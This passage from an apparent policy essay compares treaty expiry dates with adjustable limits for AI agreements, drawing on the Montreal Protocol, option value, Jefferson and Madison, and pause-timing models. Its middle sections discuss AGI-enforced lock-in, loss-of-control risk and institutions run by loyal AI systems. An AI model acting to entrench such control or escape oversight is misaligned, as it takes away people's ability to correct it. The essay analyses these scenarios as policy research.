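The protocol also discouraged countries from staying out by requiring its parties to ban trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined. Developing countries had an extra ten years to meet the limits, and from 1990 they could get help with the expense from a fund. China and India, which had objected to the original terms, joined after the parties agreed to create the fund. Every member of the United Nations is now a party.

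The case for cuts also grew stronger as scientists learned more about the ozone layer and as substitutes became cheaper. A procedure for changing limits is much easier to use when most of the parties want to change them in the same direction.

### Adjustable limits or an expiry date

The treaties differ most in what it takes to change a rule and what happens if the parties fail to agree:

| Tool | Who has to agree | Who is bound | If they do not agree |
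|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry with renewal by consent | All parties | All parties | The limits end |
| Lifting the Antarctic mining ban before 2048 | All consultative parties | Parties that ratify | The ban continues |
| Amending the Outer Space Treaty | A majority | Parties that accept | The old text stands |
| Adjusting the Montreal Protocol | All parties or, failing that, two-thirds | All parties | The old limits stand |
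| Amending the Montreal Protocol | Two-thirds to adopt it, followed by ratifications | Parties that ratify | The old text stands |

The speed of revision matters more for a technology that changes quickly. Finke contrasts ozone loss, which was slow and roughly linear, with AI development, which is fast and exponential. Suppose a treaty caps the computing power used to train an AI system, and better methods triple what developers can do with the same amount every year. The cap would in effect become about twice as loose in the eight months that the first Montreal adjustment took, about ten times as loose in the 25 months that the amendment took, and 243 (3⁵) times as loose over a five-year term with no changes.

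An expiry date forces even a government content with the old rules to negotiate at the end of the term, as in Koremenos's model, but it does nothing to keep a limit up to date before then. An adjustable treaty lets governments update the limit much sooner, though it doesn't force them to.

Adjustments also work only if states will accept limits they have not individually approved. In the ozone talks, the United States, the largest producer of CFCs, wanted stricter limits. A country that leads in a military technology would be less likely to let others tighten its limits by vote. It might accept a fixed-term treaty more readily, because it would know the most it could be asked to do before the treaty ended.

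The parties may also disagree about whether to tighten or loosen a limit. Some governments might see a new AI capability as proof of danger, while others might see it as too important to give up. An adjustment procedure cannot settle such a dispute, so the limit would stay as it was.

Even the Montreal Protocol was slow to deal with new products. Manufacturers replaced many of the banned chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. HFCs were not on the protocol's list, so the parties could not limit them by adjustment and needed an amendment. Governments first proposed one in 2009 and adopted one in Kigali in 2016, which took effect in 2019. A treaty on a faster-moving technology would need to define its scope by the danger as well as by a list of products, or developers could move outside the limits within months.

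The Montreal Protocol does use expiry dates, but for exceptions to its limits. Developed countries had to stop using the pesticide methyl bromide in 2005, but farmers who had no workable substitute could ask for an exemption through their governments. The parties approved about 16,000 tonnes for that year. Each exemption lasted only a year or two, and then the ban applied unless the parties renewed the exemption. Governments therefore had to keep showing that their farmers still needed the chemical, and the approved amount fell to a tiny fraction of the 2005 figure.

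## The cost of committing too early

The first limits on ozone-depleting chemicals were too weak, but this did little lasting harm because governments soon tightened them. A mistaken rule does more damage when it is hard to change. Governments that adopt a hard-to-change rule early give up the chance to choose a better one once they know more. Economists call the worth of that chance option value.

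### How economists measure option value

Two papers worked out this idea. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied natural areas that a government could preserve or develop. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A government could keep the forests and still build the road later, but removing the road would not bring back the old forests.

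In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) admitted to replacing uncertain future benefits with their average and choosing the option with the higher total, as analysts usually did at the time. This method undervalues waiting because it ignores that a government can wait to see how things turn out before deciding.

In the simplest model there are two periods, and the government learns the true benefits at the start of the second. Let P be the second-period benefit of preserving the land and D the benefit of developing it. If E stands for an average over everything that might happen, the option value is

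E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]).

The first term is the average result of choosing after learning the facts, and the second is the result of choosing now, based on averages. The difference is never negative, because a government that learns something can still make the choice it would have made without it.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* lists three conditions for option value to exist: uncertainty, a decision that is hard to reverse, and some way to learn more. Waiting gains nothing if the uncertainty will never clear up.

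Option value doesn't depend on risk aversion, because states learn which choice produces the larger total, and this helps even a risk-neutral state. The gains from renegotiation in Koremenos's model do depend on risk aversion, because states there learn only how a fixed total is divided.

### An example with two policies

Suppose a group of governments must choose between two policies for a new technology, and each is equally likely to be right. The group gains 10 per period under the right policy and loses 10 per period under the wrong one. After one period, the governments will know which policy is right.

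A permanent choice over two periods is worth 0 on average, since a gain of 20 and a loss of 20 are equally likely. If the governments choose for one period only, that period is also worth 0 on average, but they can then adopt the right policy for the second period and gain 10. The option value is therefore 10. If renegotiating reduces that gain by 2, the temporary choice is worth 8.

The talks might fail, however. Suppose that this happens with probability q, and that failure leaves the governments without a policy and costs them 5. The temporary choice is then worth

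10(1 − q) − 5q − 2 = 8 − 15q.

This is positive as long as q is below 8/15, or about 0.53. The governments should therefore choose the temporary policy even if the talks are nearly as likely to fail as to succeed.

That conclusion depends heavily on the numbers. If a lapse set off an arms race with a loss of 50 instead of 5, the temporary choice would be better only if the risk of failure were below about 13 percent. The chance of learning matters as much. If the first period has only an even chance of revealing the right policy, the value falls to 3 − 10q, and the governments can accept at most a 30 percent risk of failure. If the chance is one in five, the expected benefit of learning only just covers the cost of the talks, so a temporary policy isn't worth having even if the talks are certain to succeed.

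Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whatever the government decided. That is often untrue of technology. Under a five-year cap on AI training, governments would learn how well they can enforce a cap, but they would learn less about the systems that developers were stopped from building, and could still be unsure at the end of the term whether those systems were dangerous.

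Estimates of option value vary widely. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to count benefits to other countries. In a survey about cleaning up an Iowa lake, researchers put the value of another year's learning at more than 75 percent of what people would pay for the improvement, though they had only 158 responses. We can infer little about treaties from these figures, except that option value can be a minor or a major consideration.

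### The proposal for explicitly temporary commitments

William MacAskill applies similar reasoning to advanced AI in the final essay of Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025). His argument has two stated premises:

1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well as a person, could enforce commitments indefinitely.
2. On some important questions, people do not yet have the wisdom to know what the right decision looks like.

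He concludes that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a set time, such as twenty years, unless the people they govern reauthorise them. The argument also depends on a third premise, that people will judge these questions better later. This is plausible if they use the time to reflect and have good advice, but an expiry date in a treaty does not ensure either.

MacAskill also suggests measuring the term in computation instead of years, because AI might squeeze decades of change into a short period, and twenty years would then be far too long to wait. Suppose that a law ends once the world has done twenty times as much computation as in the law's first year, and that the yearly amount doubles every year. The total reaches 15 times the first year's amount after four years and 31 times after five, so the law ends during its fifth year. Such a term would be hard to administer, since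 somebody would have to measure computation everywhere, and a state that wanted to be free of the law could end it sooner by running more computers.

MacAskill names three areas where temporary commitments seem especially useful, but he says he has not examined any of the essay's proposals in depth.

**Rights for AI systems.** Governments may have to decide whether to protect AI systems from mistreatment, or to let them own property and charge for their work. A temporary rule keeps the legal question open, but some of its effects will last. If AI systems can own property for twenty years, they may own a great deal by the time the law expires, and taking it away could be unjust and difficult. If the law denies them protection and they turn out to be able to suffer, nobody can undo what happened to them in the meantime.

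**Space resources.** The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. MacAskill worries that a country or company with a brief technological lead could seize enough of this energy to permanently outgrow all its rivals. A temporary ban on large claims would suit this problem well because the resources would still be there when it ended, whereas a temporary permission could let in first claimants who might be impossible to dislodge. MacAskill also suggests the reverse of a relaxation condition, in which restrictions begin only when a stated event occurs, such as the space economy reaching 1 percent of the size of the Earth's.

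**A project to build AGI.** Forethought argues that whoever controls AI far more capable than people could gradually become something like a world government. The project's founding rules might therefore matter for a very long time, which is a strong reason not to make them permanent at the start. MacAskill is more tentative here, saying only that the idea could apply. He concedes in a footnote that the parties might spend huge resources competing for influence before each reauthorisation. The naval build-up of the 1930s suggests this concern is serious.

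### Could AI make a commitment permanent?

The premise about indefinite enforcement rests on Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that AGI would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

The institution would first have to preserve its goal. Later readers of a written constitution have to guess what its authors would have thought about new problems. An AI system could instead learn the authors' intentions in detail, and the institution could store exact copies of that system in many places. Copying also protects against errors. If each of three copies has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong at a given point, the chance that a majority are wrong there is about 0.03 percent. With five copies it is about 0.001 percent.

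The institution would also have to keep its AI systems faithful to the goal while they learned about a changing world. It could regularly reset them to an earlier state, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and start a fresh copy of the original to judge hard cases. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, compares this last measure to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

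Finally, the institution would have to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues assume it has uncontested military and economic dominance. It could run loyal AI systems that far outnumber people, and use them to watch for dangerous weapons or rival powers.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and overthrow solid, but are less sure about keeping AI systems faithful. Nobody yet knows how to reliably give an advanced AI system a chosen goal. They think this problem would be easier for a dominant institution, because it could run slow and expensive checks and ban competitors that skipped them. They claim that such an institution is feasible, but not that anyone is likely to build one.

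A bad rule harms the people who live under it even if it eventually ends. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that nothing would last forever, because even a power that dominated the Earth would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. He may well be right, but people would still have to live under a bad rule until it ended.

A treaty between rivals is harder to make permanent, because neither is dominant. MacAskill thinks two countries could still make one permanent if they could verify that all the AI systems and robots in both armies and police forces were built to uphold it. Each would have to let the other examine some of its most secret technology. The United States and Russia could not even keep up missile inspections under New START, so such verification seems a long way off politically as well as technically.

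If rivals did manage to enforce a treaty through AI systems, announcing an exit or a suspension might no longer be enough to escape its terms, because a government that tried to break them could find that its own forces would not obey. Even the consent of all the parties, which can end any treaty today, might not be enough if the founders had not designed the AI systems to allow it. This makes it more important to write an expiry date into the treaty, but the same systems could also enforce that date, making it more likely that the treaty would end on schedule.

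MacAskill's argument does not depend on the most extreme of these claims. A mistaken rule that AI systems enforced for a century would already do great harm, and a century of enforcement is much more plausible than a trillion years of it.

### Jefferson's case for laws that expire

MacAskill cites Thomas Jefferson as a famous supporter of his idea. In September 1789, as the French were drafting a constitution, Jefferson wrote to James Madison from Paris to ask whether one generation has a right to bind another. Jefferson, in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, argued that it does not:

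1. The earth belongs to the living "in usufruct", meaning that they may use it but must pass it on undamaged. The dead have no rights over it.
2. Nobody can therefore burden land with debts beyond their own lifetime. Otherwise one person could use up the income of several generations to come.
3. A whole society has only the rights of its members added together, so it can't do this either. One generation stands to the next as one independent nation to another.
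4. A society's decisions lose their authority once most of the adults who were alive to make them have died. Using a French table of 23,994 deaths, Jefferson calculated that half of all people aged 21 or over would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years.
5. No public debt should therefore last more than 19 years, and every constitution and law expires after the same time.

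Jefferson foresaw the objection that a new generation can repeal a law it dislikes. He replied that the power to repeal would be as good as an expiry date only if a majority could always get its way. In practice, he argued, representation is unequal, factions capture public councils, and bribery and private interests obstruct the majority. He concluded that a law with a limited term is "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal".

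Jefferson's argument differs from MacAskill's because it rests on consent. His conclusion would apply even to a perfect law about which there was nothing left to learn, whereas option value gives no reason to let such a law expire. The two arguments also suggest different answers to how long a law should last. Jefferson's term depends on how long people live, so it would be longer today, while the best term for learning depends on how quickly evidence arrives.

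MacAskill notes that Jefferson's argument would fail if the living generation were immortal, and he thinks advanced technology might make that possible. He suspects we should then treat a person's self far enough in the future as a different person. If so, people could have a reason to limit what they impose even on their own future selves.

### Madison's reply

In his February 1790 reply, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison called the idea "a great one" but doubted that it was compatible with human affairs. He divided a society's acts into three classes and found different problems with each.

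Madison's objections to expiring constitutions were practical. He worried that a frequently revised government would lose the respect that comes with age, which helps even the most rational government. Regular revision could also create harmful factions. And if the public failed to act before the constitution expired, the country might have no government at all.

Some laws contain promises that a legislature can't simply take back, such as public debts. For these, Madison rejected Jefferson's principle as well as its application. He argued that the living have a natural claim only to the earth in its natural state. They also inherit the improvements that the dead made, and they owe the dead something in return. A country may borrow to repel an invasion that would have harmed its descendants for generations, and it may need more than 19 years to repay the debt. Madison's test was whether a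 generation passes on more burdens than benefits.

Madison expected the worst effects from the expiry of ordinary laws. Most property rights depend on these laws and would vanish unless legislators renewed the laws in time. People who wanted the old rules back would fight those who wanted new ones. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and people would work less steadily because they could not be sure of keeping the results. Harstad makes much the same point about investment before a renegotiation, using models of climate treaties.

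Madison then argued that the obstacles Jefferson saw to repealing a bad law also make it hard to renew a good one. Factions that can block repeal can also block renewal, which could lead to anarchy.

His own solution was tacit consent, under which people who do not object to a law count as accepting it. He argued that society could hardly do without this idea, because majority rule itself rests on an agreement that every member must have accepted. If silence did not count as acceptance, everyone who came of age would have to approve that agreement expressly before a majority could bind them.

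Madison still thought the principle useful in particular cases, and as a "salutary curb" on a generation tempted to burden its successors. He would have liked the United States to announce it, but had little hope that Congress would.

### Repeal or renewal

The disagreement about repeal is partly about probabilities, as the example with two policies can show. Suppose the governments adopt a permanent policy but can try to change it after the first period. If they chose correctly, they keep it. If they chose wrongly, they hold talks, which reduce their payoff by 2 and succeed with probability r. If the talks fail, the wrong policy continues. The permanent policy is then worth 10r − 1 on average, compared with 8 − 15q for the policy that expires.

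If talks always succeed, the permanent policy is worth 9 and the temporary one 8, because governments that chose correctly the first time do not have to negotiate again. The temporary policy can be better only if attempts to renew it are more likely to succeed than attempts to revise the permanent one. If renewal fails 20 percent of the time, the temporary policy is worth 5, and it is better only if attempts to revise the permanent policy would succeed less than 60 percent of the time.

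Jefferson in effect thought that r was low, and Madison thought that q was high. The pause in whaling gives Jefferson some support, because a minority of votes is enough to keep it in place. Madison has some support from New START and the WTO's promise on digital duties, which both lapsed.

Automatic renewal is the counterpart of Madison's tacit consent. It keeps a commitment from lapsing by accident, but it removes most of the pressure to reconsider that Jefferson and MacAskill want.

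### What an expiry date does if power has shifted

When a temporary agreement expires, the parties may no longer have equal bargaining power. Suppose that two states can get a total of 100 a year by cooperating. When they sign, each could get 30 a year without an agreement, so they split the extra 40 evenly and receive 50 each. Twenty years later, one could get 70 on its own and the other only 10. If the agreement expires and they bargain in the same way, the stronger state will get 80 and the weaker one 20.

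A permanent agreement would have entitled the weaker state to 50, but the stronger state could have gained 20 a year by breaking it. If AI systems enforced the agreement, the stronger state could not break it. The permanence MacAskill warns about would then protect the weaker state, while an expiry date would expose it. The opposite was true of Intelsat's second stage because the members waiting for new terms expected to become stronger.

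MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" to describe how a temporary advantage could become permanent. A government that is secure for ten years might use that time to make itself secure for the next twenty, and then use those twenty years to secure the next forty. A law that expires after twenty years offers little protection if, by then, the government it was meant to restrain controls the vote on renewing it.

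Even a temporary treaty that expires on time may not keep the future open. Finnveden and colleagues consider something locked in once there are far fewer ways it could plausibly turn out in the long run. If a country gains a decisive lead while the treaty is in force, the treaty's end will not restore the possibilities that existed when it began.

Temporary agreements therefore need to limit shifts in power during the term as well as set an end date. A temporary ban on large claims in space would do this directly. A shorter term, or one whose length depends on computation, would also help because the parties would meet again before a lead had grown too large.

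Another approach is to make the procedure for renewal permanent and leave everything else temporary. Finnveden and colleagues suggest it may be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. They add that some lasting rules may be necessary to stop anyone from locking in bad values. But permanent voting rules would have to specify who can vote, including whether AI systems can, which is one of the questions MacAskill wants to leave open.

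## The cost of committing too late

When governments delay a commitment, other states may lose interest in the deal or use the time to make themselves harder to restrain. Governments can also use a commitment to delay a technology, and people then go without its benefits while the restriction lasts. An early agreement to pause AI development would avoid the first problem but cause the second.

### Deals that depend on not knowing who will win

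Some commitments cannot wait because, like insurance, they depend on nobody knowing who will need them. In an example Forethought gives when discussing the Outer Space Treaty, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of dominating the other and controlling 10,000 units of resources, and a 50% chance of being left with 1 unit. Each would value that gamble no more than a guaranteed 100 units.

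Forethought measures the value of resources by their base-10 logarithm, so winning 10,000 units is worth 4 and losing, which leaves 1 unit, is worth 0. At even odds, the gamble is worth 2 to each of the two sides, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. A deal that gives each side 100 units would therefore leave neither worse off, and they could divide the remaining 9,800 units as a gain.

That gain shrinks as the odds become clear. If p is the chance that the United States wins, the gain is

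10,000 − 10⁴ᵖ − 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾

where the last two terms are the smallest amounts that the United States and China would accept.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other would accept | Gain left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

An equal split suits both countries until the leader's chance of winning passes about 92 percent. Beyond that, the leader demands more than half, and once it is certain to win, it has no reason to sign.

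On average, a government that is behind reduces the gain by waiting in the hope that the odds will swing back. Suppose the leader has a 90 percent chance now and, in a year, is equally likely to have 81 or 99 percent. The gain would then be 8,256 or 879 units, an average of about 4,568, compared with 6,016 today.

The leader may still prefer to wait. If the two countries always divide the gain evenly, waiting a year is worth as much to the leader as a guaranteed 7,488 units, while signing today would give it only 6,989. Waiting is worth just 1,349 to the weaker country. The weaker country would have to accept less than half the gain to get the leader to sign now, but both would do better than by waiting if, for example, the leader received 8,000 units and the weaker country 2,000.

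These results rely on strong assumptions. If the countries valued resources by their square root, the gamble would be worth 2,550 units to each and the gain would be about 4,900. If they cared only about the average amount, they would gain nothing. They also have to agree on the odds. If each put its own chance of winning above 92.5 percent, each would demand more than half and no deal would be possible. Dulles's attitude to the arms race in 1955 suggests that overconfidence is a danger. The Outer Space Treaty, an early agreement, is a more encouraging example.

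Forethought describes two other kinds of early deal, mostly with private individuals in mind. One concerns how rich the world will become. Suppose Annie and Bob will each have 100 units of wealth if AI makes the world rich and 10 if it does not, with even odds, and that only Bob is averse to risk. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 in the rich world, and she agrees to pay him 8 in the poor one. Her expected wealth rises from 55 to 66. If Bob's utility is logarithmic, his prospects were worth as much to him as a guaranteed 31.6 units before the deal and are worth 35.5 after it. Two states with different attitudes to risk could make a similar trade.

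The other kind concerns moral questions. Someone who thinks resources would do far more good if a certain moral theory is true can trade away some of their resources in other cases for more in that one. Two equally rich powers could gain only a limited amount this way, because each could at most double its resources in the case it cares about.

### Objections to early deals

The most serious problem is enforcement. A country that has won can take all 10,000 units by breaking its promise to share them, and sanctions mean little to a country that dominates everyone else. Forethought considers having both sides grow at the same pace and punish small breaches. This works only if each can observe the other, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about the future. Governments might also install AI systems that uphold the terms even against their owners, build a joint enforcement body,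 or merge some of their functions. Forethought is more hopeful than not, but admits that leaders may find these arrangements too strange or untested. A reader of its summary, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, objected that powerful parties have often broken earlier deals.

An unreliable deal can still be worth signing. If an equal split has a 50% chance of holding, and the countries return to the original gamble if it fails, the deal is worth as much to each country as a guaranteed 707 units, compared with 100 for the gamble alone. But a failed deal may leave one side worse off than before. If a country slows down because it trusts the agreement while its rival races in secret, its odds of winning will fall below 50%.

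Early deals may also be unwise. In the 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people sold them almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Governments could likewise sign away resources before understanding how those resources could be used. That would be a poor decision from the start, unlike a sensible bet that happened to lose.

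Forethought proposes several guardrails:

- **Tests.** Only parties that can show they understand a deal may enter it.
- **Voiding.** An impartial body, or an AI model the parties agree on, can cancel a deal that was clearly misconceived when they made it.
- **Caps.** Nobody may stake more than a set share of their future resources, such as 10 percent.
- **Limits on use.** The winner of a deal may not use the resources for harmful purposes such as weapons.

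Nobody could impose the tests on a great power. Voiding is risky between states, because the winner would have every reason to claim that the deal had been a mistake. Caps are more promising. Suppose the two countries agree only that the loser will get a tenth of the total. Each then has an even chance of 9,000 or 1,000 units, which is worth

√(9,000 × 1,000) = 3,000 units.

That is far closer to the 5,000 from an equal split than to the 100 from no deal. By cheating, the winner would also gain only 1,000 units instead of 5,000, so a modest deal would be easier to enforce.

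A fixed term is another way to keep a deal modest. It limits the harm if a country's values change or its leaders relied on bad advice. But Forethought concedes that it brings the usual problems of expiry dates, because countries race for advantage before the deal ends and the new terms favour whoever is stronger by then. The deal would therefore stop insuring the country that fell behind just when it needed protection.

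### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a broader problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, governments can easily change its course, but they cannot foresee its harms well enough to know what to change. By the time the harms are obvious, companies and users depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the 1900s thought the motor car's most serious effect was the dust it raised from untarred roads.

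Collingridge recommended choices that are easy to correct, and did not think better forecasting would solve this problem. For a treaty, that means terms like the Montreal Protocol's adjustable limits.

Forethought's argument also implies that agreement is easiest early, but its reason is that rivals later learn who will win, whereas Collingridge's was that society becomes dependent on the technology. This difference affects what governments can sensibly settle first. They can agree to share the gains from AI before they know how the technology will work, but choosing a good limit on training requires knowing a great deal about it.

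### What states do while they wait

Delay also affects how states behave before they negotiate. In *Regional initiatives and the cost of delaying binding climate change agreements*, Beccherle and Tirole (2011) analysed climate talks that left binding commitments to a later negotiation. Economists already knew that countries emit too much without a binding agreement, because each bears only part of the damage. Beccherle and Tirole found that countries also try to secure a good bargaining position, which keeps emissions high even after they reach an agreement.

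The bargaining example from the discussion of expiry dates shows how this can happen. Two states can get 100 between them by cooperating, and each would get 30 without an agreement, so they settle on 50 each. Before the talks, one of them spends 5 on building something that would cut what its rival gets without an agreement from 30 to 10. It can now expect 60 from the negotiation and its rival 40, so it gains 5 after subtracting the spending. If both do this, they again settle on 50 each, but each has wasted 5. If what they built also reduces the total from 100 to 90, each ends up with 40 after the spending.

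This resembles brinkmanship, one of three effects that Beccherle and Tirole identify. The other two are effort substitution, in which one region does less and leaves more of the work to others, and raising a rival's costs. They apply the analysis to emission permits that a government issues in advance or lets companies save for later. Such permits create claims to pollute before the negotiators meet.

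In Harstad's models, by contrast, the prospect of negotiation makes countries invest too little in useful technology. States waiting for an AI agreement could make both mistakes, neglecting safety research and building data centres they would not otherwise want. These models don't estimate how large either effect would be for AI. But governments could reduce the temptation to overbuild, without giving up much, by agreeing early that nothing built after a certain date will count in setting later limits. The Antarctic Treaty has a similar rule for territorial claims.

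### What a pause costs

Delaying a technology has its own harms, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to calculate for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

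His simplest model considers only people alive today. They have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, building it immediately gives a longer average life than never building it when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If successful AI extended the average remaining life only to 60 years, the threshold would be 33 percent.

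Governments can also wait for safety research to reduce the risk. Let p₀ be the risk today and r the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ (1/40) before superintelligence and m₁ (1/1,400) after it. Bostrom's formula for the best wait, in years, is

(1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the expression in brackets is 1 or less. The waits below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column follows from the formula.

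| Yearly fall in risk | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% | Risk left after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | Unchanged |
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

The longest waits come when safety research makes slow but useful progress. If it makes no progress, people die during the wait and the risk stays the same. If it makes very fast progress, a short pause is enough. The last column shows the level of risk at which the formula favours going ahead. When research reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, that level is a 19 percent chance that everyone dies.

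The best wait depends heavily on the assumptions. If research reduces a 50 percent risk by 1 percent a year, the best choice in the model is not to wait. If people also value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, the best wait becomes 29 years. The model also spreads deaths too evenly over time. In it, 2.5 percent of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. That rate would rise as people now alive grew older, so the model exaggerates the harm of a short pause more than that of a long one.

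In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that researchers learn fastest once they can study the finished system. On that assumption, developers should move quickly until they have it, then pause before releasing it widely, often for a few months or a few years. He warns that pausing too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again. An international ban could also become permanent by accident, because no competitor would be left to end it and each new group of leaders might find a reason to wait. The pause in whaling shows that this can happen even when a decision includes a date for review.

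### What the calculation leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that this work ignores future generations, who would never exist if AI killed everyone. He also thinks most people would reject the gamble if asked, and that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. He worries that policymakers will take the numbers literally.

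In reply to similar criticism, Bostrom said that he studies this perspective as one part of a more complex view and does not endorse it as the whole truth. He acknowledges that very long delays could be right for someone who gives weight to future generations, if they reduce the risk of extinction. Another reader argued that the perspective Bostrom studies implies that earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on tiny chances of immortality.

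In the model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is also equivalent to the certain death of 97 percent of people. The model therefore implies that killing nearly everyone would be justified if it let the rest live for 1,400 years. Few governments would sign a treaty on that basis. Still, the critics do not show that delay is harmless. Even a government that cares mainly about future generations should prefer a one-year pause to a ten-year one if both make AI equally safe.

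### How much safety a pause buys

Nobody knows how quickly safety research would reduce the risk of losing control of AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines what this means for governments that must write the rules before they find out. In the paper's scenario, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of it. These numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgments rather than measurements.

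A year's pause at the start reduces that chance to 40 percent if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. By the same formula, the chance would be about 57 percent if research were half as productive and about 76 percent if it achieved nothing. If developers also move their capability researchers' computing power into safety work during the pause, the chance falls to 15 percent, provided that they afterward use no more computing power for capability research than they would have used without the pause.

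Gan and Bostrom disagree about when to pause. In Gan's main scenario, pausing early is best because what researchers learn during the pause protects people from every later system. Waiting until the ninth month is better only if more capable AI triples the productivity of safety research and half of the earlier knowledge becomes useless. Even then, waiting reduces the risk only from 30 percent to 27 percent.

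A treaty might limit both danger and delay. In Gan's scenario, the final system would start out about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes at least 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. If the treaty allows a year's delay, developers have 30 months. They cannot meet both limits if safety research is less than 57 percent (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes.

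Gan also describes a plan that would work if research were at least 69 percent as productive. Developers would spend a year on safety research alone, then continue it while developing new systems at the original pace. At that minimum productivity, the plan leaves an 8 percent risk, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. If governments are not confident that safety research will be at least that productive, they have to choose between promising an end date and promising a level of safety.

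### Building capacity before rules

Governments could also prepare to regulate without restricting much yet. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend this for AI that could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They think market competition gives companies too little reason to prevent large-scale harm, but that strict early rules could drive development elsewhere or target the wrong risks. They also argue that governments need years to build expertise, so if governments start only when the dangers are unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed."

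They want governments to require reports from leading developers, protect whistleblowers, learn to test new models, and write definitions that regulators can update quickly. They also recommend security standards to prevent model theft. They expect taxpayers to bear nearly all the cost, with little burden on companies.

Much of this is sensible however AI turns out. Testing and reporting would help a government that later wanted strict rules, and might persuade another government that it didn't need strict rules. They would also produce some of the evidence that option value depends on. This approach is close to Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to correct.

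The claim that the burden would be negligible is less convincing. The proposals include mandatory testing before release, which could hold up a product for months if a test went badly. Winter and Bullock also argue that the stakes justify virtually anything that slightly improves the odds of a good outcome. That argument could just as easily justify the heavy rules they want to avoid.

Governments with the capacity to act do not always do so. The whaling commission's scientists developed a method for setting catches, but its members never used it. A government that has learned to test AI systems could still hesitate to restrict them once its economy and armed forces depended on them.

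The strategy also mainly concerns domestic policy. It would keep regulatory options open, but it would not stop rivals from building up before a negotiation or learning which of them will win. Winter and Bullock recommend that governments share information with close allies, but an agreement to share the gains from AI, and any system for checking compliance, would have to include rivals.

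## How proposed AI agreements would end

Several researchers have proposed agreements under which the United States and China would restrict AI development. Most of these proposals describe the restrictions in far more detail than how they would end. Some restrictions would end on a set date, and others only when someone judges that development has become safe enough. AI companies have also suggested limits tied to measured levels of capability.

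### What makes a good condition for lifting a cap

The most detailed account of how an agreement would end is Finke's, which imagines one between China and the members of NATO. This agreement caps the computing power a developer may use to train an AI system. A few countries outside it could still build advanced AI, although they are well behind. The members cannot switch off one another's chips, so a government that breaks the rules mainly risks its reputation. The agreement would end gradually, as the members raised the cap each time events met a condition for relaxing it.

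Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, in this order of importance:

1. Accuracy. The condition should hold once the danger has fallen and not before, even if companies or opponents of AI try to manipulate it.
2. Preservation of sovereignty. A government that changes its mind should have a plausible way out.
3. Verifiability. All the members should be able to tell whether the condition holds.
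4. Precedent. Similar conditions should have worked in earlier treaties.

This ranking depends on what the governments believe. Finke assumes that they fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, which would make them readier to accept intrusive checks and untried rules. Finke also assumes that they expect large economic gains, so they badly want to know when they can safely resume.

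Finke also assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of China's. A larger lead would let the United States press for accuracy at the expense of verifiability, provided it cared mainly about safety. But the lead may be shrinking. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put China's best downloadable model about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones. Closely matched rivals would probably care more about verifiability.

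### Seven ways to end the restrictions

Finke rates seven types of condition:

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
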